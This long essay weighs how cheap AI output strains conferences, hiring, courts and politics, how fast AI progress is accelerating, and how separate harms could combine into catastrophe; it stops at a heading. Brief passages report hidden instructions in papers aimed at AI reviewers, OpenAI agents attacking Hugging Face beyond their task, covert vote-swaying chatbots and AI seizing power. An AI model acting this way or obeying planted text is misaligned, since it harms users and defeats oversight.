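In theoretical computer science, AI can do some of the research itself as well as the writing. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. Its committee of 99 researchers explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that people can now use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or perhaps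 many more if they did nothing.

The committee therefore changed the rules. Each author may appear on at most five papers. Authors must give their names, post the paper publicly and submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose how.

In early November, STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers, slightly more than the top of the committee's range. If every paper needed three reviews and the committee wrote all of them, each member's load would rise from about 24 reviews to about 50. Fewer papers may be under review, however, because the videos were due two weeks later and STOC treats a paper without one as withdrawn.

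The new rules didn't keep submissions near the old level, but they may still have held the number down, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived under the old rules. A limit of five can't do much about growth that comes from more people submitting one or two papers each.

The video rule is more ambitious because it tests whether an author understands the paper. *Reading Messy Proofs*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, shows how this differs from checking whether a proof is right. In 1985, a graduate student spent many hours verifying every step of a difficult proof, but had nothing to say when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it. Today a computer can do the verifying. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that in November, members of the community around the proof-checking language Lean confirmed an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis,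 about 17 million lines of code long, before any mathematician understood it.

Proof checkers can replace human effort as a guarantee of correctness, at least for papers that come with machine-readable proofs, but they don't help a committee decide which of 1,665 correct papers deserve an audience.

### What young mathematicians are losing

Papers also determine who gets a job. Fortnow, a complexity theorist and co-author of the same blog, writes in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that hiring committees can't easily tell what a candidate contributed to an AI-assisted paper, and that disclosures will become less reliable once careers depend on them. Recommendation letters used to help, but many now seem to be AI-written too.

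A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones, and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. This would reduce the reward for producing dozens of mediocre papers. But it would favour people who built a long record before July 2026 over those who started their doctorates last year. Someone who can generate fifty papers would also keep an advantage, since they could submit the best three.

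Early-career mathematicians, the people most affected, are worried about AI. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports on 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions. According to *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026), about 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, and only 9% said more likely. About 77% felt less motivated to do research. *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital) reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to.

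These figures probably overstate the gloom in the profession. Participation was voluntary, and the survey began as a departmental questionnaire for a letter about the trouble AI was causing, so unhappy people had more reason to answer. The main question also measured the direction of change but not its size, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has stopped applying for jobs. On the other hand, people answered before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, so the figures miss any gloom the proof caused.

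If even a modest share of these students leave, mathematics will have fewer people who can judge what AI produces. Their leaving would be an example of what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. The survey can't show whether they will leave, because students' intentions during an alarming autumn are a poor guide to what they will be doing in five years.

Some respondents said they had stopped talking about unfinished work. One described a visitor who heard about a problem the group was still working on and came back with an AI-generated proof. Mathematicians could once discuss open problems freely partly because a rival would need months to solve one, and no rule about submissions will restore that openness.

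In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that mathematicians care less about who proved what first and compete instead on understanding, judgment and exposition. Departments would hire on the basis of talks, discussion and oral examination as well as papers. This would remove much of the reason for secrecy. But it would greatly change how the profession awards status, and a student on the job market can't make that change alone.

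### More papers, weaker signals

Other sciences show the same pattern on a much larger scale. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. After researchers appeared to start using language models, they posted about a third more papers to the repository for physics, mathematics and computing, and over 50% more to those for biology and social science. The increase was largest for researchers who were probably not native English speakers.

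The study also tested whether good writing still indicates good research. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers written without AI, but with a worse chance among papers written with AI. This is the problem from the letter example in real data, and it is slightly worse here because a reader who still trusted polished prose would now do worse than one who ignored it.

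Kusumegi and colleagues had to infer from the text who used AI, and researchers may start using it just when they have a lot to write up, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. Part of the increase is also good news, because a chemist in Seoul who used to spend weeks on English grammar can now spend that time on research.

Deng and colleagues cite *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 41 million papers. It found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. But the data go back to 1980 and cover AI methods of every kind, most of them used for analysing data, so the study is weak evidence about writing that AI makes easy to produce.

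Journals could try to screen out AI text with detectors. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* collects several tests of Pangram, the detector that Russell and colleagues used on newspaper articles. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 306 abstracts that predated language models, and it caught all 297 AI passages written from simple prompts. It missed 10% when the AI imitated a particular author's style. Even with no false alarms in 306 abstracts, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 1%, which could mean more than a dozen false accusations at a conference the size of STOC.

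Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be the wrong test for most purposes, because it would flag the Korean chemist's honest research and pass an AI-generated proof that someone had rewritten by hand.

### Job applications and interviews

The best evidence on cover letters comes from Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that before language models, employers valued tailored proposals, and workers who wrote them were more likely to finish the job. Once AI could write the proposals, both patterns largely disappeared. Using a model of the market, they estimate that if written applications carried no information, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

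That is a real loss, but employers would still hire able people most of the time, because they have other information. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied an AI writing tool on the same site and found that employers shifted their attention to workers' past reviews. That shift helps employers but not beginners, who have no reviews. It could be a small part of why firms have cut back on hiring people in their early twenties, though nobody seems to have tested that.

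AI can also do some of the extra interviewing. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Either an AI or a human recruiter interviewed each applicant, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by humans, and 17% more of them were in the job a month later. *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, in Chicago Booth Review, suggests that AI's consistency across many conversations may help it find the right people.

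This experiment is the strongest evidence for any remedy in this area because it was large and measured what happened after hiring. However, it covered only one kind of job, which consists mostly of talking clearly to strangers. An AI interviewer also can't detect whether an applicant at home is reading answers from a second AI, so interviews may have to take place in a supervised room to remain useful.

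### Courts and invented cases

In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about AI fabrications, which grew from about 120 decisions in May 2025 to more than 500 by that November. Lawyers filed many of the documents containing the fabrications, and people representing themselves filed many others.

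Fines haven't stopped the practice, but the rate per user might have fallen, because far more people were using AI by 2025. The database includes only the cases that a judge noticed and wrote about. Even if the true number is many times higher, it is tiny compared with the tens of millions of cases that courts handle every year.

Fabricated citations are also among the easier problems to fix. A citation used to show that somebody had found and probably read the case. It no longer does, but a clerk or a simple program can look the case up in seconds. A misdescription of a real case is harder to catch, because somebody has to read the case.

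The larger change may come from people without lawyers. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that poor Americans got too little legal help, or none, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. High legal costs kept bad claims out of court, but also a great many good ones. If AI lets a tenant contest an illegal eviction, it adds to the court's workload but makes the legal system work better.

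Courts have to hear people, so they can't cap submissions at five or reject a case because the talk was poor, as a conference can. If filings doubled and the number of judges stayed the same, everyone would wait longer, including people with strong claims. Delay also helps whichever side benefits from the status quo, which in an unpaid wages case is the employer.

### Persuasive chatbots and public opinion

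Politics also uses effort as a filter. A legislator who gets 200 individual letters about a bus route learns that 200 people care enough to write. For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), the political scientists Kreps and Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT, wrote the others. The legislators' response rate was less than two percentage points lower for the AI emails.

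A greater fear is that AI will change what voters think. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something else, AI shifted their ratings by about 13 points. Elite debaters, who had been paid to research the issues for eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000, shifted them by 8.3. AI also raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

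The debaters took about a minute and a half to write each reply and averaged 54 words, while AI answered almost at once and averaged 294. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. So AI seems to win by supplying more information rather than through special insight into people. Human effort had limited how much argument anyone could deliver, so persuasion is another case where AI makes output much easier to produce.

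*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to daily life, giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the quiet persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

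Both experiments found that a focused argument with an AI is powerful, but they differ on whether people will have one. Participants in the first experiment were paid to discuss a policy, but as Velez and colleagues point out, a chatbot can't make its users sit through a political argument. If a conversation moves people by 13 points, 2% of voters agree to have one, and half the effect lasts until the election, average opinion would move by 0.13 points, and by less if the other side has a chatbot too.

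The people who volunteer would probably also be the wrong ones for a campaign, because someone who chooses to chat with a party's bot is more likely to lean towards its policies already. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to a policy but only 3.7 among those who already leaned towards it.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI persuasion worked outside experiments, its effects should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can already use it. The paper finds no evidence of such effects. Covert campaigns are designed to be hard to see, which weakens the argument a little. But campaigns that had found a cheap way to shift votes would presumably spend heavily on it, and that spending would be hard to hide.

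Even if all this is right, a company that runs a popular chatbot could instruct it to sway how people vote, and it wouldn't need to recruit volunteers because it already has users. A shift of one percentage point across the electorate would be enough to decide a close referendum. The company would have to keep the instruction secret from its own staff and from researchers who test its models, so this seems unlikely in a country with a free press and several competing chatbots. It seems much more likely where the government controls the only chatbots people can use.

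### Do institutions erode or adapt?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that AI as companies now build it will destroy civic institutions such as courts, universities and the free press. They give three reasons. AI erodes expertise, because people who hand over hard tasks stop learning how to do them. It weakens decisions by producing answers without the debate that would have exposed their flaws. And it isolates people, who consult a machine instead of asking colleagues.

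Hartzog and Silbey argue that an institution depends on people who know one another, accept responsibility and can challenge the rules from inside. On this view, a journal would still be in trouble even if its AI reviewers picked exactly the right papers, because no young scientist would learn to judge research by reviewing it. The mathematicians who no longer discuss unfinished work are good evidence for the third reason, although a handful of anonymous accounts can't show how common such secrecy is.

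Institutions can change. Universities survived printing, cheap calculators and the internet. STOC rewrote its rules within months of the problem becoming serious, and some changes were overdue. Fortnow asks why it took AI to make the field put quality ahead of quantity. Huiberts's *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* describes how many hiring committees and funding agencies in parts of Europe already judge people on a few selected papers. This shows that the practice is workable, but not that it can identify people who understand their AI-assisted work.

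So far, the evidence for the proposed remedies is uneven:

- **Oral examination** has the best record. A 2022 review of hiring research by Sackett and colleagues found that interviews in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions predict performance better than any other common method, with a correlation of 0.42, against 0.19 for unstructured ones. A recorded video is a weaker test than a live talk because nobody can ask the speaker a question. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) also worries that videos will hurt people who aren't native English speakers. That is a reasonable fear, since the conference lets reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone.
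- **Submission limits** stop extreme cases. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health capped researchers at six grant applications a year, after some had used AI to submit more than 40 in one round. Limits do much less about overall volume. ICLR, a large AI conference, allowed 20 papers per author and only one for newcomers to the field, and its submissions still tripled, from 20,000 to 60,000.
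- **Identity checks** work against one person posing as many. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million public comments on a 2017 internet regulation were fake, and that a single college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. A check would have stopped that student. It wouldn't stop a million real people from each sending a letter that AI wrote.
- **AI review** can help human reviewers. In an experiment on more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR in 2025, 27% of the reviewers who got AI feedback revised what they had written. It is easier to game if AI makes the decision. That same year, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive.

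Easily produced AI output has clearly weakened some signals that institutions relied on, and Hartzog and Silbey are right that it can also damage working relationships. But none of these institutions has come close to collapse, and several have found partial substitutes for those signals within a year or two, so "death sentence" is much too strong for the evidence so far.

Questioning people directly is the best substitute for judging them by their written work, but it also takes the most time. A mathematics department can question five finalists for an hour each and learn more about them than it did by counting papers. A state court can't do that for every tenant, and a legislator can't do it for every constituent who writes. Small, well-funded institutions that can choose whom to admit will therefore probably adapt best, and public institutions that have to take everybody will probably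 adapt worst.

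## What would turn a hard adjustment into a catastrophe?

Institutions can adapt to cheap AI output if they have time to change their rules, and workers and economies can also adapt with enough time. A hard adjustment is more likely to become a catastrophe if it comes too fast, if separate harms make one another worse, or if people can't later regain what they lost.

### Ten million jobs at two speeds

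Suppose AI displaces 10 million US workers, roughly the number one survey of experts implies for 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. That is 400,000 people a year if the losses are spread over 25 years, but 3.3 million a year if they happen over three.

US employers already lay off about 1.7 million people a month and hire about 5 million, according to recent figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job turnover survey. The table compares the two speeds with these flows. Its last two rows show the number of people displaced each year multiplied by the time each takes to find work.

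| | Over 25 years | Over 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced per month | 33,000 | 278,000 |
| Compared with current layoffs | 2% | 16% |
| Compared with current hires | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Extra people unemployed at any time, if finding a job takes six months | 200,000 | 1.7 million |
| The same, if it takes a year | 400,000 | 3.3 million |

The slow version would barely show up in national figures. The fast one would add one percentage point to the unemployment rate, or two if finding a job took a year. That would be painful, but the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 added about five points.

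These comparisons are somewhat too reassuring, because most hires fill a job that somebody has just left, and a displaced claims handler isn't qualified for most of those jobs. Faster displacement also makes the search longer. If 3.3 million people a year are leaving similar office jobs, they will compete for the same vacancies, so a year is a more realistic estimate than six months.

Job losses also tend to come in bursts. The economists Jaimovich and Siu found that most of the decline in routine US jobs since the 1980s happened around recessions, when firms reorganise. So even if displacement takes 25 years, much of the damage could happen in three or four bad years.

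### Is AI progress speeding up?

The most striking recent evidence of acceleration comes from OpenAI's records of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model's predictions are. A perplexity of 3 means they are about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely options. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, for models going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

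*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14% a year.

This could mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but there is a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It could then have applied two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power at once. The earlier data fit this explanation, since GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity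 As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). If the improvement since 2022 had come at a constant rate, the loss would have fallen by just under 0.05 a year, about twice the slow rate. A sevenfold acceleration therefore depends heavily on treating the stalled years as normal.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. The loss also leaves out half of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve problems.

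Broader measures of capability show a smaller change. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, looked at Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. On that index, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, possibly because both began large-scale training in reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. It found none on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

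The loss broke its trend in 2026 while the broader indexes did not. METR hypothesises that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises.

The speed of AI progress depends most on whether AI is now doing the research that improves AI, because each advance could then speed up the next. In interviews in August and September 2025, 20 of 25 leading researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says AI has advanced drastically faster since about this summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation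 of AI.

Outsiders can't easily check this. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained very uncertain.

Counts of AI-written code are a poor measure of how much research gets done. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this increase makes it plausible that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. The two figures differ because research output doesn't grow in proportion to the amount of code.

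Google DeepMind's experience supports that distinction. In October, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

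But a month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if improvements are getting harder to find, because a lab would then need more and more help from AI just to keep a steady pace.

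Progress at the frontier has probably sped up, but by a factor closer to two than seven, and it is unclear how much of the speedup is due to AI doing research.

### Why adoption could stay slow

A laboratory can train a better model in months, but an employer may take years to reorganise around it. This is the central argument of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products and adopting them, and argue that adoption is the slowest because people, organisations and laws have to change. Electricity took nearly 40 years to raise factory productivity much, because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines laid out around steam engines.

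They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which seemed accurate when its developer tested it but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. After a few such failures, hospitals will want evidence from their own wards before they trust the next tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument further in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), written with Stephan Rabanser and others. They tested 14 models and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten can impress in a demonstration and still be useless for running a payroll unsupervised. METR's *Notes* describe a related problem from earlier in the year. Roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests would not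 have satisfied the software's maintainers. Both studies used models that are now out of date, and newer ones may well be more reliable.

Adoption in 2026 has been faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. The share of US firms using AI rose by about seven percentage points in less than a year, to nearly a quarter. At that rate, it would reach 80% in about seven years. But that share counts any use of AI, and reorganising a company takes far longer than starting to use it. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey who used AI spent only about 1.5 hours a week on it.

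The strongest objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that new firms have nothing to reorganise. A travel agency that starts with AI agents and six employees doesn't need to persuade anyone to change, and it could take customers from a rival with 600. Firms can also get software agents over the internet, whereas electric motors had to be shipped by rail. But a new bank or clinic still needs a licence, capital and customers who trust it, so new firms can take customers fastest in lightly regulated businesses.

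Displacing 10 million people in three years would therefore require a much sharper change in how firms operate than anything in the data so far. But 25 years looks too slow if AI keeps improving at its present rate. If firms take a long time to use what AI can do, the eventual change could also be more abrupt, because a recession might push many of them to catch up at the same time.

### How separate harms could combine

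Even a manageable rise in unemployment could be dangerous if it coincided with other problems. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) examines this possibility. A polycrisis is a set of crises that together do more damage than they would separately. Bales breaks the argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact to make the total much worse, and the result will be large enough to cause or amount to a catastrophe.

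The harms include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth. Bales could have considered them in pairs. For example, hackers might steal the designs of an AI-developed weapon. Instead, he looks for a more general mechanism, and finds it in the ways that some harms could weaken a society's ability to deal with all the others:

- **Unrest.** Rising inequality leaves many ambitious people shut out of the elite. They can draw on popular anger to challenge it, and a government busy with the conflict governs less well.
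- **Exhaustion.** Responding to one emergency uses up people and money that another needs. At the height of Covid, Britain's health service had little capacity for anything else.
- **Insulated elites.** People with private hospitals and gated communities notice less of the harm and have less reason to fix it.
- **Confusion.** If people can't agree on what is happening, they will struggle to agree on a response.

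A small difference in a government's capacity can determine whether harms stay manageable or grow. Suppose a government can handle 100 units of harm a year, and AI causes three harms of 40 units a year each. The government could handle any two, but all three leave 20 units unhandled. If each unhandled unit cuts the next year's capacity by half a unit, capacity falls to 90, then 75, then about 53, while unhandled harm grows from 20 units to about 68. If the government instead adds 20 units of capacity in the first year, it can handle all three harms and its capacity doesn't fall.

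Bales describes three ways such a spiral could end in catastrophe. A small group could gain extreme and lasting power. People could hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody is in control, much as Kulveit and colleagues argue. Or AI systems could seize power from a society too weakened to stop them. He defines catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so a severe depression would not qualify unless it led to that.

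He claims only that this is plausible enough to study. He compares this approach to NASA's, which investigates how a mission could fail without first proving that it will. He also deliberately leaves out much of AI's possible benefit, such as stronger cyber defence and more capable governments, because he wants to understand the worst cases. That is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it means the paper provides no basis for estimating how likely a polycrisis is.

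Bales acknowledges that harms can also make a society better at responding. A dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. Something like this happened in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei cites the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Visible shocks seem more likely than gradual harms to produce this response, so a slow loss of jobs or influence may be more dangerous in this respect than a spectacular failure.

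### Testing one crisis scenario

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the financial research firm Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah, imagines one such spiral in detail. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Citrini presents it as a scenario, not a prediction. The story has four main links.

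**AI replaces well-paid office workers very quickly.** This is the least plausible link, at least on Citrini's timetable. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 and would have to rise 6.2 points, to 10.2%, in about a year and a half. In a labour force of about 170 million, that is roughly 10.5 million more people out of work. The rise would be about twice as fast as in the three-year case above, and larger than in the Great Recession. Payroll data so far show weak hiring of young people, not mass layoffs of experienced workers.

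**The savings don't return to the economy as spending.** Citrini calls the result "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches households. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, replied in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) that cost-cutting technology normally lowers prices and raises real incomes, so people can buy more. The economist Noah Smith objected that the scenario lacks an explicit model of the whole economy.

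Whether spending falls depends largely on who receives the savings. Suppose firms cut wages by 100 and spend 20 on AI instead, and that the workers would have spent 90. If competition forces firms to pass the remaining 80 on to customers as lower prices, and customers spend 72 of it, total spending barely changes, because AI suppliers spend their 20 too. If owners keep the 80 and spend only 30, spending falls by 40. A central bank can fill part of that gap by cutting interest rates, and investment in new data centres fills some of it too. The economists are right that lost wages don't automatically cause a slump, but one is possible if profits pile up faster than anybody spends or invests them.

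**Falling incomes cause a financial crisis.** In Citrini's story, software companies default on loans from private funds, and then well-paid homeowners struggle to pay mortgages that banks had considered very safe. This is believable if the first two links hold. Lenders assume that a programmer who loses one job will find another at similar pay, so a permanent fall in programmers' wages would mean they had misjudged many borrowers at once.

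**The government fails to respond in time.** Recent history suggests that it would act quickly. In late March 2020, as the pandemic shut businesses, Congress approved payments so large that total household income rose that year, even though unemployment hit 14.8% in April. But employers wanted most of those workers back, and unemployment was below 4% by the end of 2021, so the government only had to support them temporarily. Supporting people whose jobs were gone for good would cost far more, and Congress might argue about it for years.

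Citadel Securities also questioned whether firms could automate so quickly. It noted that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% over the previous year, and argued that heavy demand would raise the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks. This is a good argument against a collapse within two years, but it is weaker over ten years, since companies can build more data centres.

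Even if all four links held, the result would be a deep depression, and societies have recovered from those before. The depression would become a lasting catastrophe only if the usual ways of recovering no longer worked.

### Damage from mediocre AI

AI could cause a crisis without outperforming people. In the fictional Slopworld scenario, AI remains mediocre, but companies replace architects, doctors and air traffic controllers with it because it is cheap and most buyers can't tell the difference until later. As people leave more of their thinking to chatbots, politicians gut education and universities lose grant funding. Fewer real experts remain to correct the AI's mistakes, and eventually planes crash and power grids fail. The story ends when a faulty warning system starts a nuclear war.

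Even its author considers this very unlikely, and the ending would require an extraordinary run of bad decisions. Buyers would notice if planes crashed, and insurers would notice sooner. The route is more plausible for services whose quality is hard to judge, such as therapy or teaching. It would also be slow to reverse. For example, a country that had stopped training structural engineers for fifteen years would first have to find people to teach new ones.

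### What ended earlier shocks

Past economic disasters show how people have regained their position, and how far this depended on somebody needing their work.

| | How deep | How long | What restored people's position | Did it depend on demand for labour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Depression, United States | Output fell by more than a quarter; unemployment reached about 25% | Output recovered by about 1936; unemployment fell below 5% only in 1942 | Easier money, public works, union rights, then war production | Partly at first, heavily by the end |
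| China trade shock, United States | 2 to 2.4 million jobs lost between 1999 and 2011 | Places recovered in the 2010s; many of the workers never did | New service jobs, mostly for other people | Yes |
| Soviet collapse, Russia | Output fell by about 40% | Output recovered in the second half of the 2000s | A cheaper currency and expensive oil | Much less |

The Depression is the best example of a recoverable shock, because it was extremely severe but American workers had more power in 1945 than in 1929. War production ended mass unemployment because factories and the army needed almost everybody. Union membership grew from about 3 million in 1933 to about 14 million in 1945, and strikes were an important part of that growth. Workers who occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, in the winter of 1936 to 1937 were able to force the company to recognise their union because it couldn't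 make cars without them.

But the first remedies came when employers needed workers least. In 1932, with millions out of work, American voters elected Franklin Roosevelt, whose government created relief programmes, public jobs and state pensions. This is good evidence that people can win help through votes when employers don't need them. It is weaker evidence about a permanent loss of work, since most politicians of the time expected the unemployed to work and pay taxes again.

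The China shock shows that even slow displacement can do lasting harm. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimate that it led to 2 to 2.4 million job losses, or about 200,000 a year, half the rate in the 25-year case above. The losses did so much damage because they were concentrated in towns that depended on furniture, textiles or electronics. Autor and colleagues found in *Places versus People* (2025) that employment in these towns eventually recovered, but mainly because younger workers, immigrants and graduates took new jobs in services. Few former factory workers moved into those jobs. AI's effects might be less concentrated by town, since office work is more spread out, but they could be just as concentrated by occupation.

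Russia's collapse did more damage to people's lives than either American shock. Men's life expectancy fell from about 64 in 1990 to under 58 in 1994, and many employees kept their jobs but went months without pay. Incomes recovered strongly after 1998, and oil and gas exports paid for much of the state's share of that recovery. But Russians had lost the competitive elections they had in the 1990s by the time output returned to its Soviet level. Oil was only one of many reasons for that loss, but Russia's experience shows that an economic recovery can leave people with less political influence than they had at the economy's lowest point.

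AI could weaken the remedy that helped most in the two American cases, the eventual return of demand for workers. People would still have votes, savings and public pensions, and those in rich democracies have far more of all three than Americans had in 1929. A society that already had these protections could probably recover its income even if demand for labour did not return. It is much less certain that it could recover lost political influence, because no population in these cases did so without economic leverage.

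### Could anyone slow it down?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control AI, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but doesn't call for an immediate slowdown.

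Amodei's September essay proposes giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, then seeking a global agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds legal speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, but still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Pachocki has proposed common limits, based on pretraining loss, that a company would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but thinks a limit based on loss alone would have serious gaps.

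People agree less about who should enforce any of this. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to industry self-regulation and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Most of what exists so far is self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the White House accord, which six companies signed in September, as a single page that is light-touch by design. President Trump called it "morally binding". International limits seem further away. Amodei welcomes a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, but *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) shows how little support there is for going beyond that.

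Pacing AI development would slow the disruption only indirectly. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. If that spread the displacement of 10 million workers over five years instead of three, the annual number would fall from 3.3 million to 2 million. But firms could keep automating with the models they already have, and many have barely begun to do so.

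Governments could slow adoption more directly, for example by requiring longer notice of mass layoffs. US law already requires 60 days' notice for many large layoffs. Longer notice would not help graduates who are never hired, the group with the clearest losses so far.

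## What do forecasters expect?

The figure of 10 million displaced workers comes from a survey by Karger and colleagues, in which economists forecast the state of the US labour force in 2050 if AI progressed unusually fast. In this and other surveys, most forecasters expect AI to be at least as important as electricity, but economists expect growth and employment to stay close to past trends. Many forecasters also see a real chance of a much worse outcome. Hardly any of the survey questions are about culture.

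### Economists' forecasts for 2050

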